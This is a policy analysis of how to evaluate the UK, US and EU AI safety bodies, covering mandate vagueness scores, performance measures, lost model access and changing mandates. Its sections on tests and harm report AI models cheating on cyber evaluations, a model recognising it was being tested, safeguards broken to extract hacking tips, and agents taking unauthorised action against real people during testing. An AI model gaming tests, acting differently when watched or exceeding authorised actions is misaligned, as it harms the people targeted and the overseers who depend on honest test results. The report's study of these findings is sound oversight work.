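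The evaluators will have only a short record because the Commission's main enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). These include the powers to demand access to a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. The Commission says technical dialogues with companies will remain its "first tool of choice", so the evaluators may find few fines to count and would have to judge whether the dialogues had made models safer.

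### Where the scoring can go wrong

Two careful people will not give the same answers. Suppose the first reader marks seven of the Office's tasks as unclear in meaning, a second reader marks nine, and five tasks appear on both lists. They also agree that eight tasks are clear, so they agree on 13 out of 19, or 68%. This looks respectable, but readers who marked the same numbers of tasks at random would agree on about 51%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

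(0.684 − 0.507) ÷ (1 − 0.507) = 0.36

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.36 is weak. Agreement with Chun and Rainey's second coder was much higher on performance indicators, probably because it is easier to tell whether an indicator counts work than whether "effective governance" has an agreed meaning. Evaluators with a kappa this low should tighten their rules, score the text again, and publish both sets of scores, since the goals they disagree about are probably the ones that will cause arguments later. Kappa is undefined when both readers give every goal the same mark, as they probably would for the missing measures here, so evaluators would have to report percentage agreement instead.

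A score also covers only the text being scored. The Commission placed the AI Office under the annual management plan of its department for digital policy, and Commission departments normally use these plans to set the year's outputs, with indicators and targets. The Office could therefore work to precise targets every year even though its founding decision scores 1.00 for evaluative ambiguity. But the department can change its plan the following year, so targets in a plan bind the Office less than targets in a law would. The safest approach is to score the plan separately and not average it with the mandate.

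Priorities can also appear in less authoritative documents. The press release for the UK institute gave it the "first task" of setting up ways to test powerful new models before their release the following year. This set a priority and a rough deadline, neither of which is in the mission. Scoring the press release would make the institute's instructions look noticeably clearer, even though a press office could have removed that sentence the next day.

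Long lists of tasks can mislead in a different way, by hiding which tasks matter most. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* (2024), produced by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists 55 tasks for the Commission and the Office in 2024 and 2025, each with its legal reference. Two of the entries have identical wording and differ only in the article they cite. The list includes both giving identification numbers to the organisations that check high-risk products and deciding which models pose risks to the whole of society, but it doesn't show which matters more. An evaluator who found that 50 of the 55 tasks were done could give the Office a very favourable report even if the five failures were the most important tasks.

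The dates do not help much, because the Future of Life Institute put 47 of the 55 items under 2 August 2025. For many, this was the day a duty or power would begin. The list gave the same date for the enforcement powers, a year before the Commission could use its main ones. An evaluator working from the old list could have criticised the Office for failing to use powers it did not yet have.

### What happens when one rule changes

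A ranking is useful only if it holds up under small changes to the method. The table shows the averages after changing one rule at a time.

| Rule | UK | US | EU | Vaguest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.66 | US, UK, EU |
| Add the UK institute's three functions as goals | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.66 | US, UK, EU |
| Accept any addressee, however broad | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.66 | US, EU, UK |
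| Score priority by the number of goals | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | UK, EU, US |
| Leave priority out | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.55 | UK, US, EU |
| Score Article 64 instead of the EU's 19 tasks | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | US, then UK and EU level |

The first change brings the UK text almost level with the EU's. The functions are clearer than the mission because they name identifiable activities, such as testing models and launching research projects. With four goals, the UK text scores 0.50 for mission ambiguity, 0.50 for directive ambiguity and 1.00 for evaluative ambiguity. Its priority score rises to 0.75 because the department placed the mission above the functions but did not rank the functions against each other. The functions could reasonably be left out, because the department wrote that the institute would perform them "initially" and adjust its activities within the mission.

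Scoring priority by the number of goals is closest to what Chun and Rainey did. One goal scores 0 and nineteen goals score 1, so the American text's three goals score 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. This changes the American text from the vaguest to the clearest, though it leads the European one by only 0.01. Neither rule is obviously better. A body with three unranked goals has fewer ways to go wrong than one with nineteen, but it still has to guess which goal comes first.

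The UK average is the least stable because it is based on a single goal. One changed answer about the meaning of "minimise surprise" would move it by 0.25, from second clearest of the three to clearest, while a changed answer about one of the Office's tasks would move the EU average by about 0.01. An evaluator should be wary of any ranking that includes a one-sentence mission, and should report the four scores separately instead of relying on the average.

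The evaluative score is 1.00 for all three texts in every row. It depends only on whether a text contains a measure or a deadline, so it would not change if readers interpreted the wording differently. That makes it the safest score for a committee to quote to a minister. The research on American agencies also linked this kind of ambiguity most consistently to poor performance. The committee can respond by asking for a measure of results and a date for each goal.

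## Choosing measures of success and applying them to the UK institute

Some government bodies can show results that nobody disputes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had to make gigabit broadband available to 85% of British premises by the end of 2025. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report and accounts for 2025–26 that coverage had reached 86% by July 2025. It is harder for a committee to get an equally good measure from the UK institute, because surprises that never happen cannot be counted.

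### Who can see the work, and who can see the results

In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted agencies into four types by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see what difference that work makes.

| Type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Staff neglect whatever is harder to count, such as treating taxpayers fairly |
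| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Following procedure becomes the goal |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Managers learn about bad conduct late |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols, schools | Managers fall back on whatever they can count |

An AI safety institute is closest to Wilson's procedural type. Its director can read the transcript of every test but cannot see how many attacks or bad decisions the tests prevented. Army officers in peacetime can similarly inspect the drills and count the tanks, but they won't know whether any of it works until a war starts. Wilson expected managers like these to rely heavily on procedure. In an institute, that could mean running many well-documented tests that nobody outside uses.

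Some of the institute's work fits other types. Its red team breaks a model's safeguards, tells the company, and can try again on the next version, so both the work and the result are visible within months, much as they are in a tax office. Private advice to ministers is coping work, because the director may never learn whether a minister used it.

Wilson classified agencies by what their managers can observe. A parliamentary committee sees less than the institute's managers do, because the institute does not publish all its results. An institute that looks procedural to its director can therefore look like a coping agency to the committee. The committee would need someone with security clearance to check some of the measures on its behalf.

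### Checking whether an evaluation is possible

In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, asked why evaluations of federal programmes so rarely influenced decisions. They traced much of the problem to the programmes, many of which had undefined goals or relied on untestable assumptions about cause and effect. Some programmes had managers who lacked the power or the will to act on evaluators' findings.

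Wholey's remedy was evaluability assessment, a short study of whether a programme is ready for a full evaluation. The assessor reads the programme's documents, interviews managers and the people who will use the findings, writes down how the programme is supposed to work, and compares that with what staff actually do. The assessor then asks whether the goals are clear, whether the programme could plausibly achieve them, whether the necessary data can be obtained, and whether those users have agreed what they will do with the results.

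The UK institute would do poorly on the first question. Its 2023 mission, to "minimise surprise", scored 0.75 for vagueness on the procedure described above. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of its test results, gives a different mission, to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. This mission names who should benefit, but neither mission includes a measure of success.

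Some of the institute's goals are more plausible than others. About a hundred specialists could certainly help governments understand AI. They are less able to reduce harm, because the institute's findings and any guidance in them are not binding, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

The data exist but are split between the institute, which knows what weaknesses it reported, and the companies, which know what they fixed. In the *Trends Report*, the institute combined its results and stated that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers, so outsiders cannot use the report to follow one model from test to repair.

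Nobody has publicly agreed how to use an evaluation. Even the founding promise of steady funding depended only on continued need.

An assessor would probably conclude that the institute is ready to be evaluated on its testing and safeguards work, but not on its effect on harm. The institute should not be able to use that conclusion as an excuse. Wholey meant the assessment to end with agreed changes to the programme, so the assessor would also list what the institute must start recording now for an evaluator to judge its effect on harm in two years.

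### How measures distort the work

Any measure a committee chooses will change what the institute does. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows how this happened with the targets that the English health service used in the early 2000s. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, the recorded times clustered just below eight minutes and then dropped off sharply, which suggests that someone was altering the records.

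Bevan and Hood saw some value in targets, since reported waiting times in the health service had improved dramatically. But they argued that targets depend on two assumptions: that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, and that the people being judged will not game the numbers. They distinguished three effects. In a ratchet effect, managers hold back because they expect next year's target to follow this year's result. In a threshold effect, a minimum standard gives good performers no reason to stay well above it. In output distortion, staff meet the target at the expense of work that nobody measures.

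In *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (2002), Sandra van Thiel and Frans Leeuw described how an indicator can gradually lose its connection to performance. Staff may improve until everyone scores well and the indicator no longer separates good work from bad, or they may learn to raise the score without improving. Van Thiel and Leeuw thought vague policy goals made this more likely, because it is hard to show that an indicator has drifted from a goal that was never clear.

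The *Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This is an important finding about AI companies, but it is no longer a useful measure of the institute's performance, because a score of 100% every year cannot show whether it is getting better at its job.

Bevan and Hood suggested making measurement less predictable, auditing the data properly and questioning managers face to face. For the institute, an auditor with security clearance could pick ten reported weaknesses at random each year and ask the companies what happened to each one. If the institute does not know which ten will be picked, it has little reason to make a few cases look good. Measures should also come in pairs that trade off against each other, such as speed and accuracy. A committee should expect to replace a measure every few years but keep the old figures for comparison.

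### A chain from money to reduced harm

The case for the institute assumes that the government pays for specialists who test models, that companies fix the weaknesses those tests reveal, that ministers make better decisions because of what they learn, and that AI does less harm as a result. Any of these steps can fail, so measuring only the first or last is not enough.

The table lists two suggested measures for each link. "Measured" means there is a published figure, "asserted" means that someone involved has claimed a result without giving a figure that outsiders could check, and "blank" means that the main public sources contain neither.

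| Link | Measure | How it could distort the work | UK record, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Amount spent on the institute each year | Staff rush to use up the budget | Blank |
| Money | Number of technical staff | Managers hire to reach a number | Measured |
| Tests | Share of leading new models tested before release | The institute avoids criticism that could cost it access | Blank |
| Tests | Number of models tested | Staff do quick tests of minor models | Measured |
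| Fixes by companies | Share of reported weaknesses fixed within 90 days | Staff report only what is easy to fix | Asserted |
| Fixes by companies | Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards | Staff publish only flattering comparisons | Measured for one pair of models |
| Decisions by ministers | Decisions that relied on the institute's evidence | Staff favour alarming findings | Asserted |
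| Decisions by ministers | Share of warnings that receive a reasoned reply | Staff send trivial warnings | Blank |
| Reduced harm | Share of serious incidents the institute had warned about | Staff warn about everything | Blank |
| Reduced harm | Attacks that used weaknesses the institute had already reported | Staff keep weaknesses off the record | Blank |

#### Money and staff

DSIT allocated the institute £240 million in the research settlement for 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, compared with the £66 million that the institute lists. A New York Times article republished in The Star gave £360 million without specifying the years, so the figures are hard to reconcile. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that the latest Budget provided another £500 million, which also covers cyber defences and protection for schools,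 hospitals and councils.

These are spending plans rather than actual spending. DSIT's overview of the £15.5 billion it spent in 2025–26 lists 17 items, one as small as £2 million, but the institute is not one of them. DSIT also put the institute's funding under its outcome for growth and prosperity and the institute's work under a different outcome, "technology you can trust", so a reader has to find both passages to connect the money with the work.

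The staff figures are better. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, its chair, Hogarth, recalled that the department had one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in its 2025–26 report. This growth is a real achievement, because the salary limit for most employees is £145,000 and some gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join.

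In September 2026, after AI researchers had warned of catastrophe, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This may well be true, but funding and resources are inputs, and a well-resourced institute could be achieving very little.

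#### Tests

In its report for the year to March 2026, DSIT put the number of models tested at "more than 30", the same figure that Narayan had given in October 2025. The institute was busy in the meantime, but the published count does not reflect that work. A list of the models tested, with the date of each test, would be more useful and easy to maintain, although the institute might have to leave out some unreleased models until later.

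Counting publications would be even less informative. The AI Security Institute's blog has 23 entries for 2024, 33 for 2025 and 41 for the first ten months of 2026, but these include partnership announcements and an article on why its chief scientist joined. The short descriptions of the posts name about a dozen AI models in nearly three years, so outsiders can examine the results for only a minority of the models the institute has tested.

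Speed is a better sign of useful work. The institute released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after the company announced it in April 2026. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model. Six days is quick enough to matter to people defending computer networks, but one case does not show how fast the institute usually works.

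Accuracy is harder to judge. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's November letter to the Prime Minister included a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of runs that it was being examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The institute deserves credit for publishing these problems, but they also mean that a committee shouldn't treat a test result as a settled fact about a model.

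In tests the institute published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. No model had beaten even its smaller, weakly defended network until April. However, the models' safeguards were switched off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The tests gave ministers important evidence of how quickly hacking abilities are improving, but not of how often a real attack on a defended company would succeed.

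The institute also helps others run tests. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and has since added a collection of ready-made evaluations and tools for running AI agents safely. DSIT called Inspect "an international reference point for AI evaluations" but gave no figures for its use, so its influence has yet to be shown. The institute could count the outside organisations that publish results obtained with Inspect. This would be a better measure than downloads, because an organisation has to do some work with the software before it can publish results.

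#### Fixes by companies

Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking tips. Davies is well placed to know, but his account does not show how many problems the companies fixed, how fast, or whether the fixes lasted.

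One useful number in the *Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. This is close to an outcome, because stronger safeguards make misuse harder. But the companies might have strengthened them without the institute's work. The institute also wrote that safeguards vary between models, so a different pair could show much less progress.

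The institute could find out more cheaply whether companies act on its reports by keeping a register of every weakness it reports, with the date, the severity and the company's response, and testing again after 90 days. A yearly total that names neither companies nor weaknesses would show the results and should not help an attacker. Companies might object that some weaknesses have no quick solution. The register could include a category for those, with a reason that the auditor could check.

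#### Decisions by ministers

The institute published its first *Trends Report* in December 2025, and its blog lists no second one in the following ten months. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the first report put "hard numbers" behind a debate in which speculation was common. This was a fair claim, since the report brought together two years of results that ministers could cite. Narayan cited a later finding to Parliament. However, DSIT recorded the publication itself as the institute's key achievement of the year and did not identify a decision it had influenced.

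The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026. In Faisal's account, they warned that developers have no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as they intend. They also warned, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, and added that companies already use AI to develop new models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

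The next day, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on AI and had the letter published. This looks like a strong example of evidence reaching a decision-maker, but the letter may have added urgency to a plan that already existed. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. In September he had also promised at the United Nations to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue common safety standards. An evaluator would have to ask Burnham's advisers what the letter changed.

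#### Reduced harm

The one indicator DSIT gave for "technology you can trust", the outcome that includes the institute, is the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. The figure rose from 63% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 66% in 2025. DSIT attributed part of the overall rise to new categories of content added to the survey over time. It reported these figures under a heading about whether performance had met expectation but never stated what it expected.

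The indicator has almost nothing to do with the institute. It could improve while models became much better at helping people build biological weapons, or worsen because of a rise in scam adverts. DSIT said it was updating its indicators to match its new priorities, which it had changed in December 2025 along with its ministers. Its previous priorities were in a plan that it never published. The department has since been abolished, so whoever now oversees the institute should replace the indicator in the next report.

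A better measure would start from actual incidents. After each serious one, an independent reviewer would check whether the institute had warned ministers in writing about that kind of event, and how many months earlier. The reviewer would also count warnings about events that didn't happen, because otherwise the institute could score well by predicting everything. DSIT already had a tool for something similar, a "Tech Surprise Matrix" that it used to rank potential technology surprises. It mentioned the matrix in connection with the risk of missing economically important inventions.

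The *Trends Report* would be of limited help to the reviewer, because the institute wrote that nobody should read it as a forecast. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound. Within five months the institute had published a faster rate. Caution about forecasts is reasonable in this field, but a body whose mission was to reduce surprise could publish a few dated predictions with probabilities for a committee to compare with what happened.

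The institute's own work has already led to one documented harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its testing security and published an investigation in October. An evaluation should include both the harm and the response. Wholey wanted evaluators to define important side effects in advance, and harm caused by testing is the most obvious one for an institute that tests dangerous abilities.

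### The loss of access in autumn 2026

The institute needs models to test, and in September 2026 it lost access to some of the most important ones. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports soon followed that the institute would not get these models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

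The cause was a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy, that both companies hold back new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the request. A senior American official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that the developers were "American companies". De Zoete publicly acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model.

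The institute kept working, and on 28 September it published a test of GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Then on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, after a gap of about a month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, though the White House and the two companies had not commented. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) repeated the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change.

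It would be unfair to count the interruption itself against the institute, which has no legal power to demand a model and could not have changed an American security policy through technical skill. If the committee judged the institute by the share of models tested before release, September would look like a bad month for reasons the director could not control. But that share is a good test of the government's choice to rely on voluntary access, which turned out to depend on another government's goodwill as well as the company's.

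The department deserves some of the criticism. In July, DSIT listed agreements with the major developers among the institute's successes, but two months later those agreements did not ensure that the institute kept receiving models. DSIT did not include loss of access to AI models among the ten principal risks in its accounts. The closest risk it listed was geopolitical change, which it rated "unlikely" and discussed in terms of economic growth.

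The committee could still fairly ask the institute whether it had warned ministers that access might stop, whether it had a plan for testing models on the day they were publicly released, and how long it took to test the models it had missed. Poor answers would count against the institute. The committee could also ask ministers whether the agreements covered objections from a foreign government.

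Using access as a measure of success would also give an institute that needs companies' permission more reason not to upset them. The committee should read the access figure alongside the register of weaknesses. A sudden fall in serious findings despite full access would need an explanation, although safer models could be the cause.

### A request with a date

On 30 November 2026, the day after the letter, the Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Faisal dates the meeting to 14 and 15 December, which left the institute two weeks. Burnham wants the standards to feed into a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

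A news release ranks near the bottom of the documents that can set a mandate, but this instruction is much more precise than the 2023 mission. It has an action (publish), a subject (international standards), an obvious audience (the G20 governments) and a deadline. On the procedure that gave the mission 0.75 for vagueness, it would score 0.13 if two readers agreed on what counts as "details" and 0.38 if they disagreed. A committee could check on 14 December whether the institute had done it.

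The request is more precise than the mission because its goal is much smaller. The institute can produce the requested output on its own. Other people largely control the outcome described in the mission, and nobody measures it. Publishing a document will not make any developer safer unless governments adopt the standards and companies follow them.

The request also creates the kind of incentive that Bevan and Hood described. In a post on 12 October, the institute had already set out its views on the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. It could meet the deadline by republishing that post under a new title, and two weeks is little time to do much more. A committee should therefore compare the new document with the post and ask what it adds, such as tests that every country could repeat or a threshold at which a developer should stop. The committee could also ask which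 work the institute put off to meet the deadline.

Burnham could also set a second date to measure the results of the standards, asking the institute to report by the end of Britain's G20 presidency how many member governments had adopted them and which developers had let outsiders check whether they met them. Much of that result would depend on diplomacy, so Burnham and his ministers should be accountable for adoption, and the institute for whether the standards work when other countries' testers use them.

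## Judging a body whose mandate has changed

Burnham's request gave the UK institute an extra task without changing its mission. Governments have also made larger changes, to an institute's purpose, its place in government and the minister responsible for it. An evaluator who judges an institute's whole history by its newest mandate will fault staff for not doing tasks they had not yet been given, and will overlook tasks that the government has since removed.

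### How to compare periods

1. Make a timeline of every text that has set the mandate, and save a copy of each.
2. Judge the work done in each period by the text in force at the time.
3. List the goals that appear in one text and not in the next. For each, look for a published reason and for another body that has taken over the work.
4. Record who made each change and whether anyone else had to approve it.

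The second step is fair to staff but easy on ministers. If a minister deleted every goal that an institute was failing to meet, the institute would have a perfect record under each version of its mandate. The third step guards against this. There may be good reasons to drop a goal, so a dropped goal isn't a failure, but the government owes an explanation for it.

Comparing two periods works only for tasks that appear in both versions of the mandate. For the British and American institutes, one such task is testing advanced AI models for dangers to national security. An evaluator can apply the measures suggested for the UK institute, such as speed and repairs, to both periods. Raw counts of tests are less useful, because testing a chatbot in 2024 was a smaller job than testing an agent that works for hours on its own in 2026.

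Some projects will be under way when the mandate changes. The simplest rule is to judge a project by the mandate in force when it started, and not to penalise staff for stopping it once the mandate no longer includes its goal.

### The US institute from 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST, the standards agency, tasks with deadlines, such as publishing guidelines on safe AI development within 270 days. The Commerce Department, not the order, created the institute, at Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute carried on after Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because nobody had withdrawn the department's decision to set it up.

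| Period | Texts in force | Who issued them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Commerce Department announcement; strategic vision from May 2024 | Commerce Department | Testing, guidance, research and international cooperation begin |
| January to June 2025 | Strategic vision, without Biden's order | Nobody issued a new text | No published change |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | Commerce secretary's statement; AI Action Plan from July 2025 | Commerce secretary; White House | Adds scrutiny of foreign models and opposition to foreign rules; omits individual rights |
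| Since June 2026 | The same, plus Trump's order and a testing framework | President and White House | Adds assessments before release; officials pause public reports |

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, which controls the body's money but did not write its mandate.

For more than four months of 2025, the institute operated under a vision written by officials who had left office. In February, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) protested at reports that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary staff, with significant cuts at the institute. An evaluator should expect little of the institute in those months and would do better to question the Commerce Department, which had left it without current instructions.

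Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test for clear dangers, such as help with cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It was also to compare American models with foreign ones and resist foreign rules the administration considered burdensome. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan added the tasks of checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party positions, and of helping federal agencies evaluate AI for themselves.

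CAISI's main publication of 2025, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fits these instructions closely. CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The evaluation was a success under the text in force, but it was only one useful test in the much wider programme envisioned in 2024, and an evaluator applying that earlier vision would want to know what had happened to the rest.

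#### New instructions in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A committee should ask what changed in those agreements, because they determine what CAISI can test.

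In June Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. As of 10 September it had not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge anyone's work against it.

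Officials' public remarks also changed in emphasis. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI should focus on standards, MeriTalk reported. In July, asked about money, he told the same committee that the centre needed to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The two remarks are compatible, but a director planning a year's work could reasonably have wondered whether standards or testing mattered more.

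CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher and changed its mind within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. There was still no permanent director in November, when an Associated Press report, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), showed that the body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

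The same report cites two former officials who said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. An informal request like this leaves no text or date to put on the timeline. A congressional committee could still ask Raman who made the request and when, and whether anyone at the White House had delayed or altered a finding.

#### What became of the 2024 promises

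In the strategic vision, the Commerce Department planned for the institute to test advanced models, write guidelines and carry out research, and it also planned an international network. In 2024, the institute described its field as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

| Promise in 2024 | What happened | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models | Joint tests with the UK institute in 2024; agreements with five companies by May 2026 | Not needed, since the work continued |
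| Spread good practice in AI safety | Published test results until officials ordered a pause in June 2026 | None identified |
| Write guidelines on misuse of powerful models | Second draft in January 2025; no final version before the renaming | None identified |
| Cover risks to individual rights | Missing from the June 2025 instructions | None identified |
| Cooperate with institutes abroad | Hosted the network's first meeting; later told to resist foreign rules | Yes, Lutnick gave a reason |

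The pause in publishing is the most serious of the three unexplained lapses. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. There could be a good reason for the pause, since some results are sensitive and companies may share more with testers who stay quiet. But those are better reasons for leaving out some details than for stopping the reports.

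The case of individual rights is different. Lutnick made clear that the administration disliked the previous approach, so a narrower remit should not have surprised anyone. But the administration did not say whether another agency would study, for example, AI systems that discriminate against job applicants.

The goals in the vision had no deadlines, so the guidelines were never officially late. The budget makes the comparison harder still, because it stayed the same while the list of tasks grew. FedScoop puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in 2026 and in each of the previous two years. Some work had to be cut back, and Congress could have asked the department to choose publicly which.

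### The UK renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, and made a written statement to the House. Parliament was in recess for most of that time, but Kyle had still made the decision before he informed MPs, and nobody outside the government had to approve it.

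Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His letter was better than anything the American institute's supporters received, because it identified the subjects being removed from the remit and where they would go. The department would address bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that systems are trustworthy.

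Kyle (2025) told MPs that the institute's new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". That may fairly describe how the team spent its time, but it does not fit the mandate, because the department's 2023 founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society that the institute would investigate. An evaluator should therefore record bias as a dropped goal.

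The AI Security Institute kept some of the topics on the society list. That list included manipulation and persuasion, and the institute's website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. So the change was narrower than the slogan "from safety to security" suggests.

Kyle also gave the institute two more tasks: to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and to run a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In response to the first, the institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in most of 2025. A committee could ask the criminal misuse team for a finding as specific as this.

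Ministers have since described the institute's original purpose differently from the 2023 mission. In July 2025 a junior minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that the government had set up the institute to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). In September 2026 Narayan added two more founding purposes, working with developers to strengthen models before release and grounding policy in independent evidence. Both aims are sensible and clearer than "minimise surprise", but an evaluator who relied on either minister's account would judge the institute's first year by a purpose written later.

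### The break-up of the science department

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.

British prime ministers can rearrange departments without a vote. In June 2025, Keir Starmer moved responsibility for the government's own cyber-security from the Cabinet Office to the science department, with immediate effect (Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*). Moving a minister's statutory powers normally takes a formal order, which either House can reject. The institute has no statutory powers, so its move did not need an order.

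Parliament scrutinised the decision after it was made. The House of Lords questioned the government within days, and the science committee wrote to three secretaries of state in early August because ministers' portfolios were still unclear (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026)). MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government's reply reached the committee seven weeks after the break-up and admitted that it was still not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go. The committee held a hearing on 15 September (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes* (2026)), but all six witnesses came from outside the government, so no minister had to defend the decision there.

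#### Where the institute sits and who answers for it

Official sources still differ on which part of government the institute belongs to. At the start of December 2026, its website described it as part of the abolished department. The fact sheet of 22 July had placed it in the Cabinet Office, and a Cabinet Office press release two days later placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

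The last two disagree less than they seem to, because the new office houses both the prime minister's staff and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The website is out of date. The government's actions since July show that the institute is part of the Cabinet Office, which issued Narayan's September statement on the institute and announced that Jade Leung would step down as the institute's technology chief and become its vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

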